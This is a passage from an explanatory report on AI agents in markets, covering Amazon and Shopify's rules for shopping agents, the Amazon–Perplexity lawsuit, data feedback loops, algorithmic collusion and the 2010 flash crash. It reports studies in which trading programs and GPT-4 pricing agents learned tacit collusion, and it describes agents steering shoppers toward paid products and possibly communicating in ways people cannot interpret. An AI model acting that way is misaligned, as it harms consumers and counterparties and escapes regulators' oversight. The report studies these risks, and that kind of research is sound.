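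Batching also doesn't remove advantages other than speed. A fund with a better forecast, for example, can still profit from it in an auction. AI agents may also adapt to whatever rules they trade under. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that they could learn to delay their orders strategically, withdraw offers or avoid competing too hard.

In a market for meals or repairs, a buyer's agent could remove much of the speed race on its own by collecting offers for 30 seconds before comparing them. But agents can choose worse when they have more options. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. Waiting is also risky when goods are scarce, because an agent that spends 30 seconds comparing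 hotels may lose the last room to one that books immediately. For scarce goods, the marketplace would have to impose the same waiting period on everyone.

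## Amazon, Shopify and control over shopping agents' access and data

A marketplace operator can delay agents or refuse them access. In autumn 2026, Amazon was blocking other companies' shopping agents while it developed its own. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for independent merchants, had opened its catalogue and checkout to any compatible agent. These rules affect whose agents can learn from customers' purchases, and so whether an early lead in shopping agents could compound as the leader gathers more data.

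### Two policies

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the shops Muse visits. Shoppers who sent Muse there saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

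Agents could also cost Amazon sales and advertising revenue by choosing other shops, as The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out. Even an agent that buys from Amazon may ignore the sponsored products that a person would see while scrolling.

Amazon asks more of other companies' agents than of its own. Its spokesperson said agents should have to get a shop's consent in advance, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, only lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Buy for Me buys from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. In January, brands complained that their products had appeared on Amazon without permission (Modern Retail's *Shopify President Harley Finkelstein on why AI shopping ‘can’t just scrape information’*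 (2026)).

On 28 September, Shopify began letting agents in shoppers' browsers fill in the checkout form and, once the shopper agreed, place the order. Merchants did not have to switch this on, and McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, found no documented way to switch it off. On 13 October, Shopify added a connection that lets any compatible agent search more than a billion products and pay with Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. Until then, an agent's developer needed a deal with Shopify, such as Meta's, for the agent to do both.

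By default, the buyer confirms each purchase. But Infobae's *Shopify permite que cualquier asistente de IA compre dentro de su catálogo* (2026) reports that buyers can set a weekly, monthly or total budget and let the agent spend up to that limit without asking. This gives the agent more autonomy than Dots or Muse, where the user approves every payment.

The two companies' businesses help explain the difference. According to The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts for AI channels*, Shopify charges merchants its usual processing fees on orders that come through AI assistants, so it earns money whichever assistant finds the customer. Amazon sells its own goods and advertising, and an outside agent can take customers away from both.

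Other retailers fall in between. QVC, a shopping channel, lets agents complete purchases. Walmart sells through Google's Gemini, but its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket once a shopper picks a Walmart item, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Amazon may not stay closed to agents, and its block on Muse may partly be a bargaining position. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company was talking to agent developers, and Shopify (2026) lists Amazon among the supporters of the shared standard that Shopify's checkout uses.

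### The lawsuit against Perplexity

The courts have not settled whether Amazon can keep agents off its site. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a federal law against computer hacking.

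A federal appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The law covers people who access a computer without permission, and the court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that Perplexity's assistant was only the user's tool. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). The court left the ruling in place in September.

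The ruling gives agents no general right of access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, describes it as deliberately narrow, and according to a footnote, Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Amazon can therefore forbid its customers from sending agents, even if the company that builds the agent is not hacking. It can also keep blocking agents by technical means, as it does with Muse.

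Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that the company's statements to the judges conflicted with evidence from its own servers. The August ruling assumed that users reached Amazon through their own computers, so a court might rule differently on an assistant that worked through Perplexity's servers.

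The case was still going on in early December. The judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### The data loop, link by link

Amazon has a long record of what its customers bought and sent back. If such records make an agent better, they could feed the kind of data loop that Sharp and colleagues describe. For a shopping agent, it has four links:

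1. More people use the agent, and each errand leaves a record of what the user asked for, what the agent offered, and whether the user kept the purchase.
2. The agent's developer uses these records to improve it. If 200 people with wide feet return the same shoe, for example, the agent can stop recommending it to people with wide feet.
3. Shoppers notice that the agent makes better choices, and some of them leave rival agents for it.
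4. The new users generate more records, which the rivals don't get.

This loop can compound a lead only if the extra data improves the agent, users respond to the improvement, and rivals cannot buy, copy or synthesise equivalent data.

### How much better more data makes an agent

The typical error in an average estimated from independent records falls with the square root of the number of records. Suppose a shopping agent's mistakes follow the same rule, and that an agent that learns from a million purchases picks something unsuitable 10 times in 100.

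| Purchases in the data | Unsuitable choices per 100 | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | |
| 10 million | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 100 million | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts mistakes to about a third, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's data always makes about three times as many mistakes. But the difference in the number of mistakes shrinks as both gather more data. When the leader has 10 million records and the rival has 1 million, the rival makes nearly seven more bad purchases in every 100, which a regular shopper would probably notice. When the leader has a billion and the rival has 100 million, the difference is a tenth of that, or less than one in 100.

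*A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2021) models firms that collect data as a by-product of selling things and use it to make better predictions. A firm with little data can grow faster and faster at first, because better predictions bring more business and so more data. Eventually each extra record helps less, because predictions can at best be perfect, so accumulating data alone cannot keep a firm growing forever.

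The model also explains why a firm might give away a service or lose money at first, since customers' data is part of what it gets in return. Meta could have the same reason for making Muse free for most users, though offering a free product is also a common way to win customers.

A leader may still do lasting damage before its returns diminish. Rivals could run out of money while they are still making ten mistakes in 100, before the gap becomes tiny.

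### How strongly users must respond

Under the square-root rule, halving an agent's mistakes takes four times as much data. The loop therefore widens a lead only if an agent with half its rival's mistakes attracts more than four times as many users.

Suppose two agents each learn from the previous year's purchases, and the leader starts with 10% more users. If halving an agent's mistakes doubles its users, the lead shrinks to about 5% after one year and 0.3% after five. If halving mistakes multiplies users by eight, the lead grows to 15% after one year and 106% after five. The threshold between a shrinking and a growing lead is a factor of four. It stays the same if older records remain useful, but the lead changes more slowly.

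No one has measured this response for shopping agents. Cutting an agent's mistakes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 seems unlikely to quadruple its users, so the loop probably weakens as agents get better. The loop's strength also depends on which mistakes the data prevent. Shoppers notice when shoes don't fit, but the volunteers in Project Deal showed no clear sign of noticing when a weaker agent got them a worse price. Data that help an agent find the right size may therefore attract more users than data that help it pay less.

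An access rule can keep the loop going even if users don't respond to quality. If Amazon's agent is the only one allowed to shop on Amazon, people who want to use an agent there have to use Amazon's, even if Muse is better. Amazon then gets the records of those errands and can use them to improve its agent.

### Whether rivals can get the data

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. An agent learns across users when it infers from thousands of returns that a certain shoe is narrow, and within one user when it finds out that Maria has wide feet. Learning across users makes the agent better for everybody, so it can attract new users. Learning about Maria mainly gives her a reason to stay, because a new agent would have to learn about her feet from scratch.

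Shopify makes it easier for Maria to switch agents. Agents that connect to its Shop service can use a buyer's preferences, sizes and order history, according to techAU's *Shopify Digital Stores are now ready for customers’ agents to go shopping* (2026), so a new agent could have her shoe size from the start. Muse could open account pages and order histories on Amazon when a user told it to, but the block now prevents that. An agent with access to Maria's email can still read her old receipts, though these may not show why she returned something.

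Records of millions of other people's purchases are harder to obtain. Merchants keep their customer data when they sell through Shopify's AI channels, so an entrant could buy records from them if they agreed and privacy law allowed it. It could also learn from public reviews or have a language model simulate shoppers. But reviews come only from people who choose to write them, and simulated shoppers may reproduce the model's errors about what people want.

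Amazon doesn't have all the useful data either. It has records of what people bought and returned on its own site, while the operator of an outside agent can see what they asked for and rejected in many shops. In a lawsuit filed in November, two Comet users accuse Perplexity of collecting the address of every website they visited to benefit its assistant, even after they had switched collection off (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). Perplexity had not responded when CNA reported the suit. The allegation is unproven, but it shows how an operator with no shop of its own could gather data that a retailer lacks.

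In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) found fierce competition among the leading developers of large AI models, but also advantages of size that could lead to more concentration later. Their concerns include the market tipping towards one winner and one company controlling several stages of supply. Amazon is an example of the latter because it has both a shop and an agent. Its rivals may have excellent models but lack its purchase records and permission to access its shop.

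### How agents could weaken the biggest shops

A buyer's agent could also weaken an incumbent's position, because large shops benefit from customers who don't look elsewhere. *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) showed that even a small search cost can keep prices high when there are many sellers. Suppose every shop sells a blender for $50, and visiting another shop takes time that a customer values at $2. One shop can charge $51 and keep its current customers, since the time needed to go elsewhere is worth more to them than the extra dollar. The other shops have the same reason to raise their prices. Once they all charge $51, each can raise its price again, until the blender costs as much as it would from a monopolist.

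An agent can easily check other shops, so a shop that charges more than its rivals loses every customer whose agent compares prices. If shops can't tell agents from people, they may have to lower prices for everyone. If agents must identify themselves, as Amazon wants, a shop could offer them a lower price and keep charging the higher one to people who shop for themselves. Identification also has good uses, such as tracing an agent that misbehaves.

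Agents can also read terms and cancel subscriptions without tiring, so they could remove profits that depend on shoppers' inattention. A company that serves many shoppers can detect price differences that no single shopper could see. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper, a difference of up to 20%, according to *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026). Instacart said the tests were randomised and used no personal data, and ended them within two weeks of the groups' report. An agent with thousands of customers could make the same comparison every day and warn those about to pay more than others.

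New merchants and new developers of shopping tools could both benefit. A small merchant with a good product may need less advertising if agents compare everything in the catalogue. In June Shopify stopped requiring approval for developers who build shopping tools on its platform, so a start-up can reach Shopify's merchants without negotiating with each one. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said in January that its merchants were getting 14 times as many orders from agents as a year earlier, although such growth is easy from a very small base.

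So far, AI has not drawn many shoppers away from Amazon. PYMNTS reports that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. This suggests that people can research products with one company's AI and still buy from the same shop as before, though the figure doesn't show what those shoppers would have done without AI.

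The argument for lower prices also depends on agents comparing offers. In Microsoft's simulated market, many agents accepted the first offer they received. An agent that Amazon blocks cannot complete a purchase there and may not see the current price or delivery time, so it could miss Amazon's offer even when that offer is the best one.

### Who decides what the agent recommends

An agent that frees shoppers from one company's control may put them under another's. A person searching Amazon sees sponsored and ordinary products on the same page and can scroll past the adverts. An agent instead returns a short list, and Manchon and co-authors point out that the shopper cannot see which products it dropped or whether a seller paid for a higher ranking.

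Suppose two equally good coffee machines cost $80 and $90, and the seller of the $90 machine pays the shopping agent's operator $6 per sale. If the operator makes the agent recommend that machine, each buyer loses $10 and the operator gains $6. Over a million purchases, buyers lose $10 million, but each has no obvious reason to complain because the machine works.

An operator that also sells goods can have its agent steer shoppers towards its own products, even if it takes no commission. Regulators call this self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service more prominently than its rivals' in search results. Shoppers who kept looking could still find those rivals lower in the results, whereas a shopping agent could leave a rival's product out completely. If most shoppers relied on the same agent, a small change in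 its ranking could shift sales across the market.

Competition between agents limits steering only if users can tell when they are being steered and can easily switch agents. Shopify's open connection makes switching easier, but it also gives Shopify power, since Shopify decides which tools agents get, handles the payments and holds the order histories. Sharp and colleagues call companies in this position gatekeepers because they can change what an agent can do by changing their access or data-sharing rules. They suggest that open standards could reduce this power, though new forms of dependence could remain.

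Outsiders could look for steering much as Consumer Reports looked for price differences. They could send the same request to several agents from many accounts, record what each recommends, and compare the recommendations with independent ratings and prices elsewhere. If outside agents could not access Amazon, volunteers would have to look up its prices by hand.

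## Trading algorithms that learned not to compete

A shopper's agent that checks every shop brings prices down only if the shops undercut one another. Two petrol stations on the same road may both avoid cutting prices because each expects the other to match any cut by the next morning. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices or profit margins above the competitive level without an agreement. People find it hard to sustain without talking to each other, but some pricing and trading programs have learned to do it in simulations without communicating.

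In the best-known example, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Nobody told the programs to cooperate, yet prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

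Those programs could see each other's prices exactly. Share traders usually see only the market price, which also moves when strangers buy and sell. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could still learn not to compete.

### When breaking ranks does not pay

For traders with private information, competing means trading heavily on what they know. Suppose Cara and Dan both learn that a share priced at £100 will be worth £112 by the end of the day. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1, and both pay the final price. The order sizes in the first two rows below follow Dou and colleagues' formulas for competing traders and for a perfect cartel.

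| | Cara buys | Dan buys | Final price | Cara's profit | Dan's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Only Dan holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 | £13,500 |

If Cara and Dan trade only once, Cara should buy 4,500 shares and take the extra £2,250. If they trade new shares every day, Dan can retaliate by competing, which cuts Cara's profit from £18,000 to £16,000 a round. One round of retaliation would cost her less than she gained, but two would cost her £4,000 and leave her worse off overall.

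This assumes that Cara cares about later profits almost as much as today's. If a pound in the next round is worth *ρ* pounds to her now, two rounds of retaliation deter her only when

2,000 × (*ρ* + *ρ*²) > 2,250

which requires *ρ* to be above about 0.67. Dan must also be able to tell that she broke ranks. If random trading by others hides her order, he may not retaliate, or he may retaliate when she has done nothing. Ignoring *ρ*, Cara will hold back only if breaking ranks raises the chance of two rounds of retaliation by more than 56 percentage points.

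### Two informed programs and a crowd

In Dou and colleagues' main simulations, two AI traders know exactly what an asset is worth. They trade against a crowd that buys and sells at random, and against investors who ignore news and buy less as the price rises. A market maker sets the price from the total orders it receives, without knowing who placed them. Each asset lasts one round.

The traders use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for every action in every situation. A situation here consists of the last asset's price and true value, plus the true value of the current one. With 3,100 situations and 15 possible order sizes, each program keeps 46,500 scores. It usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as training goes on. After each round it updates one score:

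new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The programs have no information that a rival exists, cannot send messages, and are designed only to pursue their own profit. Even so, they ended up earning more than competing traders would, through two different mechanisms, in markets with very different amounts of random trading.

### Retaliation in a quiet market

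When there is little random trading, the last price shows fairly clearly how heavily the two informed programs traded. Early in training, when both programs pick orders mostly at random, large orders earn the most. Both then settle on large orders, which move the price against them, so the scores for those orders fall. Eventually small orders score higher after a moderate price move. Small orders keep the next price move moderate too, so the programs keep placing them. After a big price move, large orders still score highest, and both programs switch to them.

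That switch works as retaliation. Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to place a larger order for a single round, and it earned more than usual while its rival earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the retaliation and all the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that retaliation had sustained the arrangement.

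The programs also retaliated when no rival had provoked them. A random outside order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on average, but one of 2.5% set off about as much aggressive trading as one of 15%. A small burst of buying by outsiders can therefore change how every informed trader behaves in the next round. The model does not include bubbles or crashes, so it does not show whether this change in behavior could start one.

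### Shared timidity in a noisy market

When a lot of the trading is random, a program can learn almost nothing about the other from the last price, so retaliation cannot work. The programs still hold back, because bad luck has a more lasting effect on their scores than good luck does.

Suppose a large order earns 20 on average and a small one earns 18, and ignore the part of the score that concerns later rounds. Random buying then pushes the price up just as the program places a large order, and the order loses 1,000. The score for large orders falls from 20 to 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8. The program switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the score stays too low. If the order had instead gained 1,000, the score would have risen to 29.8. The program would have kept placing large orders, and their ordinary results would have brought the score back towards 20.

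Large orders are more exposed to such shocks, so the programs wrongly stop placing them. A single program that traded this cautiously would earn less than it could, but when every informed program does so, all of them profit because none moves the price far. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from collusion through retaliation, which they call "artificial intelligence". When one program in this market departed from the pattern for one round, its rival lost money but did not respond.

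Whether this counts as collusion is disputed. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it might not under Calvano's terminology, since it comes from a mistake in learning. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word because collusion means a secret agreement and these programs have none. He has a point about the word, but the traders on the other side lose money either way. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder to police, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither here.

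### What it does to profits and prices

In the quiet market, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, but that extra profit is small. With two traders, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do in the example above, and the programs earned about 10% more. Each program made an average profit of 54 in the model's units. Only about 5 of that came from holding back, and the rest was the normal profit from knowing what the asset was worth.

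In the quiet market, the investors who ignored news paid for nearly all of this. In the noisy market, each program again earned about 54, but the random traders bore 20 of the total loss of 108, and the investors who ignored news bore the other 88.

The price moves two thirds of the way from £100 to the true value of £112 when Cara and Dan compete, but only halfway when they hold back. Dou and colleagues found that stronger collusion of either kind made prices less informative, left them further from true value and reduced liquidity. A less liquid market is less able to absorb a sudden wave of selling, so collusion could add to systemic risk even if it moves only modest sums from one group of traders to another.

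### What weakens it

The two kinds of collusion respond differently to changes in the market, according to Dou and colleagues' simulations.

| Change | Retaliation | Shared timidity |
|---|---|---|
| More informed traders, up to nine | Weaker, from four traders upwards | Weaker |
| More random trading | Weaker | Stronger |
| More weight on future profits | Stronger | Little effect |

In the earlier example, too, holding back is harder to sustain with more traders. If nine traders learn that the share is worth £112, each earns £4,000 by holding back and £1,440 if they all compete. A trader who competes while the others hold back makes £11,111, a gain of £7,111. Each round of retaliation costs that trader £2,560, so deterrence takes three rounds instead of two. But some real markets have few serious competitors, as the London speed races showed.

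Adding random trading did not eliminate the programs' extra profits, because it weakened retaliation but made the programs more timid. These profits were highest when random trading was either very low or very high, and lower in between. Dou and colleagues warn that rules limiting a program's memory might similarly stop retaliation while making learning more biased.

There is less evidence on what happens when traders use different algorithms. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues gave every trader the same algorithm with the same settings, and judged that using identical algorithms helps collusion but is not necessary for it. In practice, traders whose systems share a base model might be nearly as similar. In the same version, Dou and colleagues acknowledged that a more advanced algorithm could disrupt the timid kind of collusion, since it might discover that large orders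 are profitable.

The way the programs trained is another reason for caution. They took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which at one round per second is about eight months to 1,600 years. Trading firms can train programs much faster in simulated markets, but rival firms would train theirs separately, whereas the programs in the study learned by trading with each other. Retaliation that relies on both programs using the same price signal may not survive separate training. Timidity probably depends less on training together, because it comes from each program's own bad luck.

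### Language models as price-setters

A language model can set prices above the competitive level without first being trained in a market, since it can already write about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave simulated sellers pricing agents based on GPT-4 and instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had asked them to collude. They held back from cutting prices partly to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went, so a firm could end up with a colluding agent because of a harmless-looking phrase in its prompt. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may price differently.

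Agents can also collude by avoiding each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. With lasting memory but no direct communication, the firms divided the markets between them and specialised, so each faced less competition in its own product. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) on collusion between a shopping platform and its sellers. The platform and sellers independently learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents, such as the first-offer bias in Microsoft's simulated market.

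### Whether collusion pays for the next upgrade

Competition normally wears away the profit from a better algorithm, as in Shimao's model, but collusion preserves some of it. If Cara and Dan hold back for 250 rounds a year, each earns an extra £500,000, which they could spend on better models or data. Their lead over less informed investors might then grow, but neither gains on the other because both earn the same extra profit.

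Collusion can also discourage upgrades. Suppose a better program would earn Cara £1,500 a round more than colluding with Dan does, until he buys it too after 100 rounds. By then she has gained £150,000. If they then compete, she earns £2,000 a round less than under collusion and loses the whole gain in another 75 rounds. Dou and colleagues argue in the March version that traders will therefore settle on similarly basic algorithms, since an upgrade race would leave almost no profit for anyone.

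That argument works only if rivals catch up quickly. A fund that expects to stay ahead for years, or that cares mostly about this year's results, would still upgrade and end the collusion. The simulated traders could not use their profits to buy better algorithms, so the idea that collusion leads to a compounding advantage is still conjecture.

Outside investors could strengthen the link. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes how capital moves to the best performers and away from the rest until they leave the market. Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, saw this happen to people who raced to trade on economic news. He was describing algorithms that win through skill, but investors who see only a fund's returns cannot easily tell skill from collusion. If money flowed to colluding funds and their rivals closed, fewer traders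 would remain, which would make collusion even easier.

### Jonathan Hall's warnings

In his May 2024 speech, Hall cited an earlier version of Dou and colleagues' study. He imagined a trading algorithm called Flo that profits by predicting what other traders will do. He argued that such algorithms would tend to collude because in a repeated game the most profitable strategy is often to cooperate until someone else stops. He also worried that agents might develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret.

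He worried more that Flo might profit from market instability and learn to amplify shocks. This behavior might appear only in a crisis. He suggested training such algorithms to follow the regulatory rule book, testing them in simulated markets with other agents, and holding the managers who use them responsible. But he stressed that these were possible future risks and that he was not seeing them in the market.

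In October 2025 he told a committee of British MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as one possible risk. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had already raised all three concerns in his 2024 speech, and he was again describing possible behavior rather than observed cases.

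## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Jonathan Hall's worry that trading programs could amplify a shock has a well-documented precedent. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when they dropped a further 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. At one point the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down nearly 1,000 points, but it closed down 348.

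No news about the companies explained the drop. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's summary, which describes the events almost minute by minute.

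### Thirteen minutes of selling

Investors were nervous about European government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow was down about 2.5%, and offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The E-mini is the Chicago futures contract from the speed race that Budish and colleagues studied. It tracks the S&P 500 index, and each contract was worth about $55,000.

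At 2:32, the fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

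High-frequency trading firms probably bought the first batch. They soon held about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They also traded heavily, which pushed up the volume, and Waddell & Reed's program responded by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

Under such a rule, the program's own sales can make it sell faster. If each contract it sells changes hands five times within a minute, that adds five contracts to the volume, and the program sells another 0.45 of a contract in the next minute. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling keeps accelerating until the order is filled.

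By 2:45 the fast traders were mostly passing contracts to each other, a pattern the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume in that time, but their holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade to show why these firms could not absorb the selling. The 16 most active short-term trading accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Meanwhile, long-term sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers had bought.

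Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, took most of the difference. They bought cheap E-minis in Chicago and at the same time sold shares, or a fund that tracks the S&P 500, in New York. These trades spread the fall from futures to shares.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, this safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. Trading then reopened with a single-price auction. Selling pressure had eased, more buyers had appeared, and the price soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

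### Shares for a penny

Many individual shares were still falling while the E-mini recovered. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

Firms also did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel afterwards. Suppose a firm buys a $40 share for $15 and resells it for $39. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it does not have and must buy another at the recovered price. Waiting was sensible for each firm, but when many waited at once, few buyers were left.

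Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, absurdly low bids that market makers had posted only because they were required to always quote a price. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them. SEC (2010) gave a preliminary count of 326 affected securities, almost 70% of them exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares. If a person sold a $40 share for $17, the sale was not cancelled, because the price was only 57.5% below that of 2:40. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

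### The feedback formula

A price fall can cause further sales, which push the price down again. Let *x* be the first fall, as a percentage, and let *f* be the further fall that each fall causes, as a fraction of it. The first fall causes a second of *fx*, which causes a third of *f*²*x*, and so on:

total fall = *x* + *fx* + *f*²*x* + … = *x* ÷ (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.5, the total fall is twice the first one, and if *f* is 0.9, it is ten times the first. At *f* = 1, every fall causes another of the same size, and only something outside the loop can stop the decline, such as new buyers or a pause in trading.

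For small falls, *f* is roughly a ratio:

*f* = sales that a 1% fall triggers ÷ sales that push the price down by 1%

If a 1% fall triggers $200 million of sales, and it takes $400 million of sales to push the price down by 1%, *f* is 0.5.

Thin liquidity raises *f* because a smaller sale can then move the price. Offers to buy the E-mini had fallen by 55% before the large order began. If the price impact of a sale is inversely proportional to the volume of those offers, the fall alone would raise an *f* of 0.4 to about 0.9. A shock that would have grown by two thirds would then grow about tenfold.

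Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, increases how much investors have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, has borrowed $80 to buy them, and must keep its debt at or below 80% of its assets. If the shares fall 5%, they are worth $95 and the fund's own money shrinks from $20 to $15, which is enough to hold only $75 of shares under the 80% limit. The fund has to sell $20 of shares, about a fifth of what it owns, whereas a fund without debt would not have to sell any.

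Similar rules make those sales happen together. If a thousand investors have told their brokers to sell at the same price, a small fall past that price triggers all their sales at once, whereas if they had chosen a thousand different prices, each small fall would trigger only a few.

The speed of selling matters because buyers need time to notice a low price, check the news and find the money. They can step in along the way if the selling takes five hours, but if each round of selling takes a second, the price collapses before they can act.

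In reality *f* changes from minute to minute, and nobody knows what it was that afternoon. The E-mini fell just over 5% between 2:41 and the pause. A fall that size would take an initial push of about 2.5% if *f* were 0.5, but only about 0.5% if *f* were 0.9.

### What caused the crash

The regulators' account focuses on the large order, and especially on the fact that it was executed without regard to price. Simulations by Aldrich and colleagues support this account by showing that such an order could produce a flash crash in that day's market conditions. But the program sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The order's size and speed therefore cannot explain the crash by themselves.

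Bart Zhou Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that arbitrage between trading venues broke down just before prices collapsed, which left the seller dependent on the buyers in one venue. At the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for the matching fund in New York. He estimates that the company lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in these conditions, so it was also one of the crash's largest victims.

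Whether high-frequency traders caused the crash depends partly on what counts as a cause. In a 2011 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2014, they wrote that the traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The 2017 version is more neutral. In it, they tested whether the link between the traders' holdings and price changes differed from the previous three days. They found little evidence that it did as prices fell, although the behaviour of slower market makers changed.

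A trading firm can do harm without changing how it trades. If it always sells its surplus contracts within minutes, it helps buyers and sellers find each other on a normal day, but adds to the selling when long-term buyers are missing.

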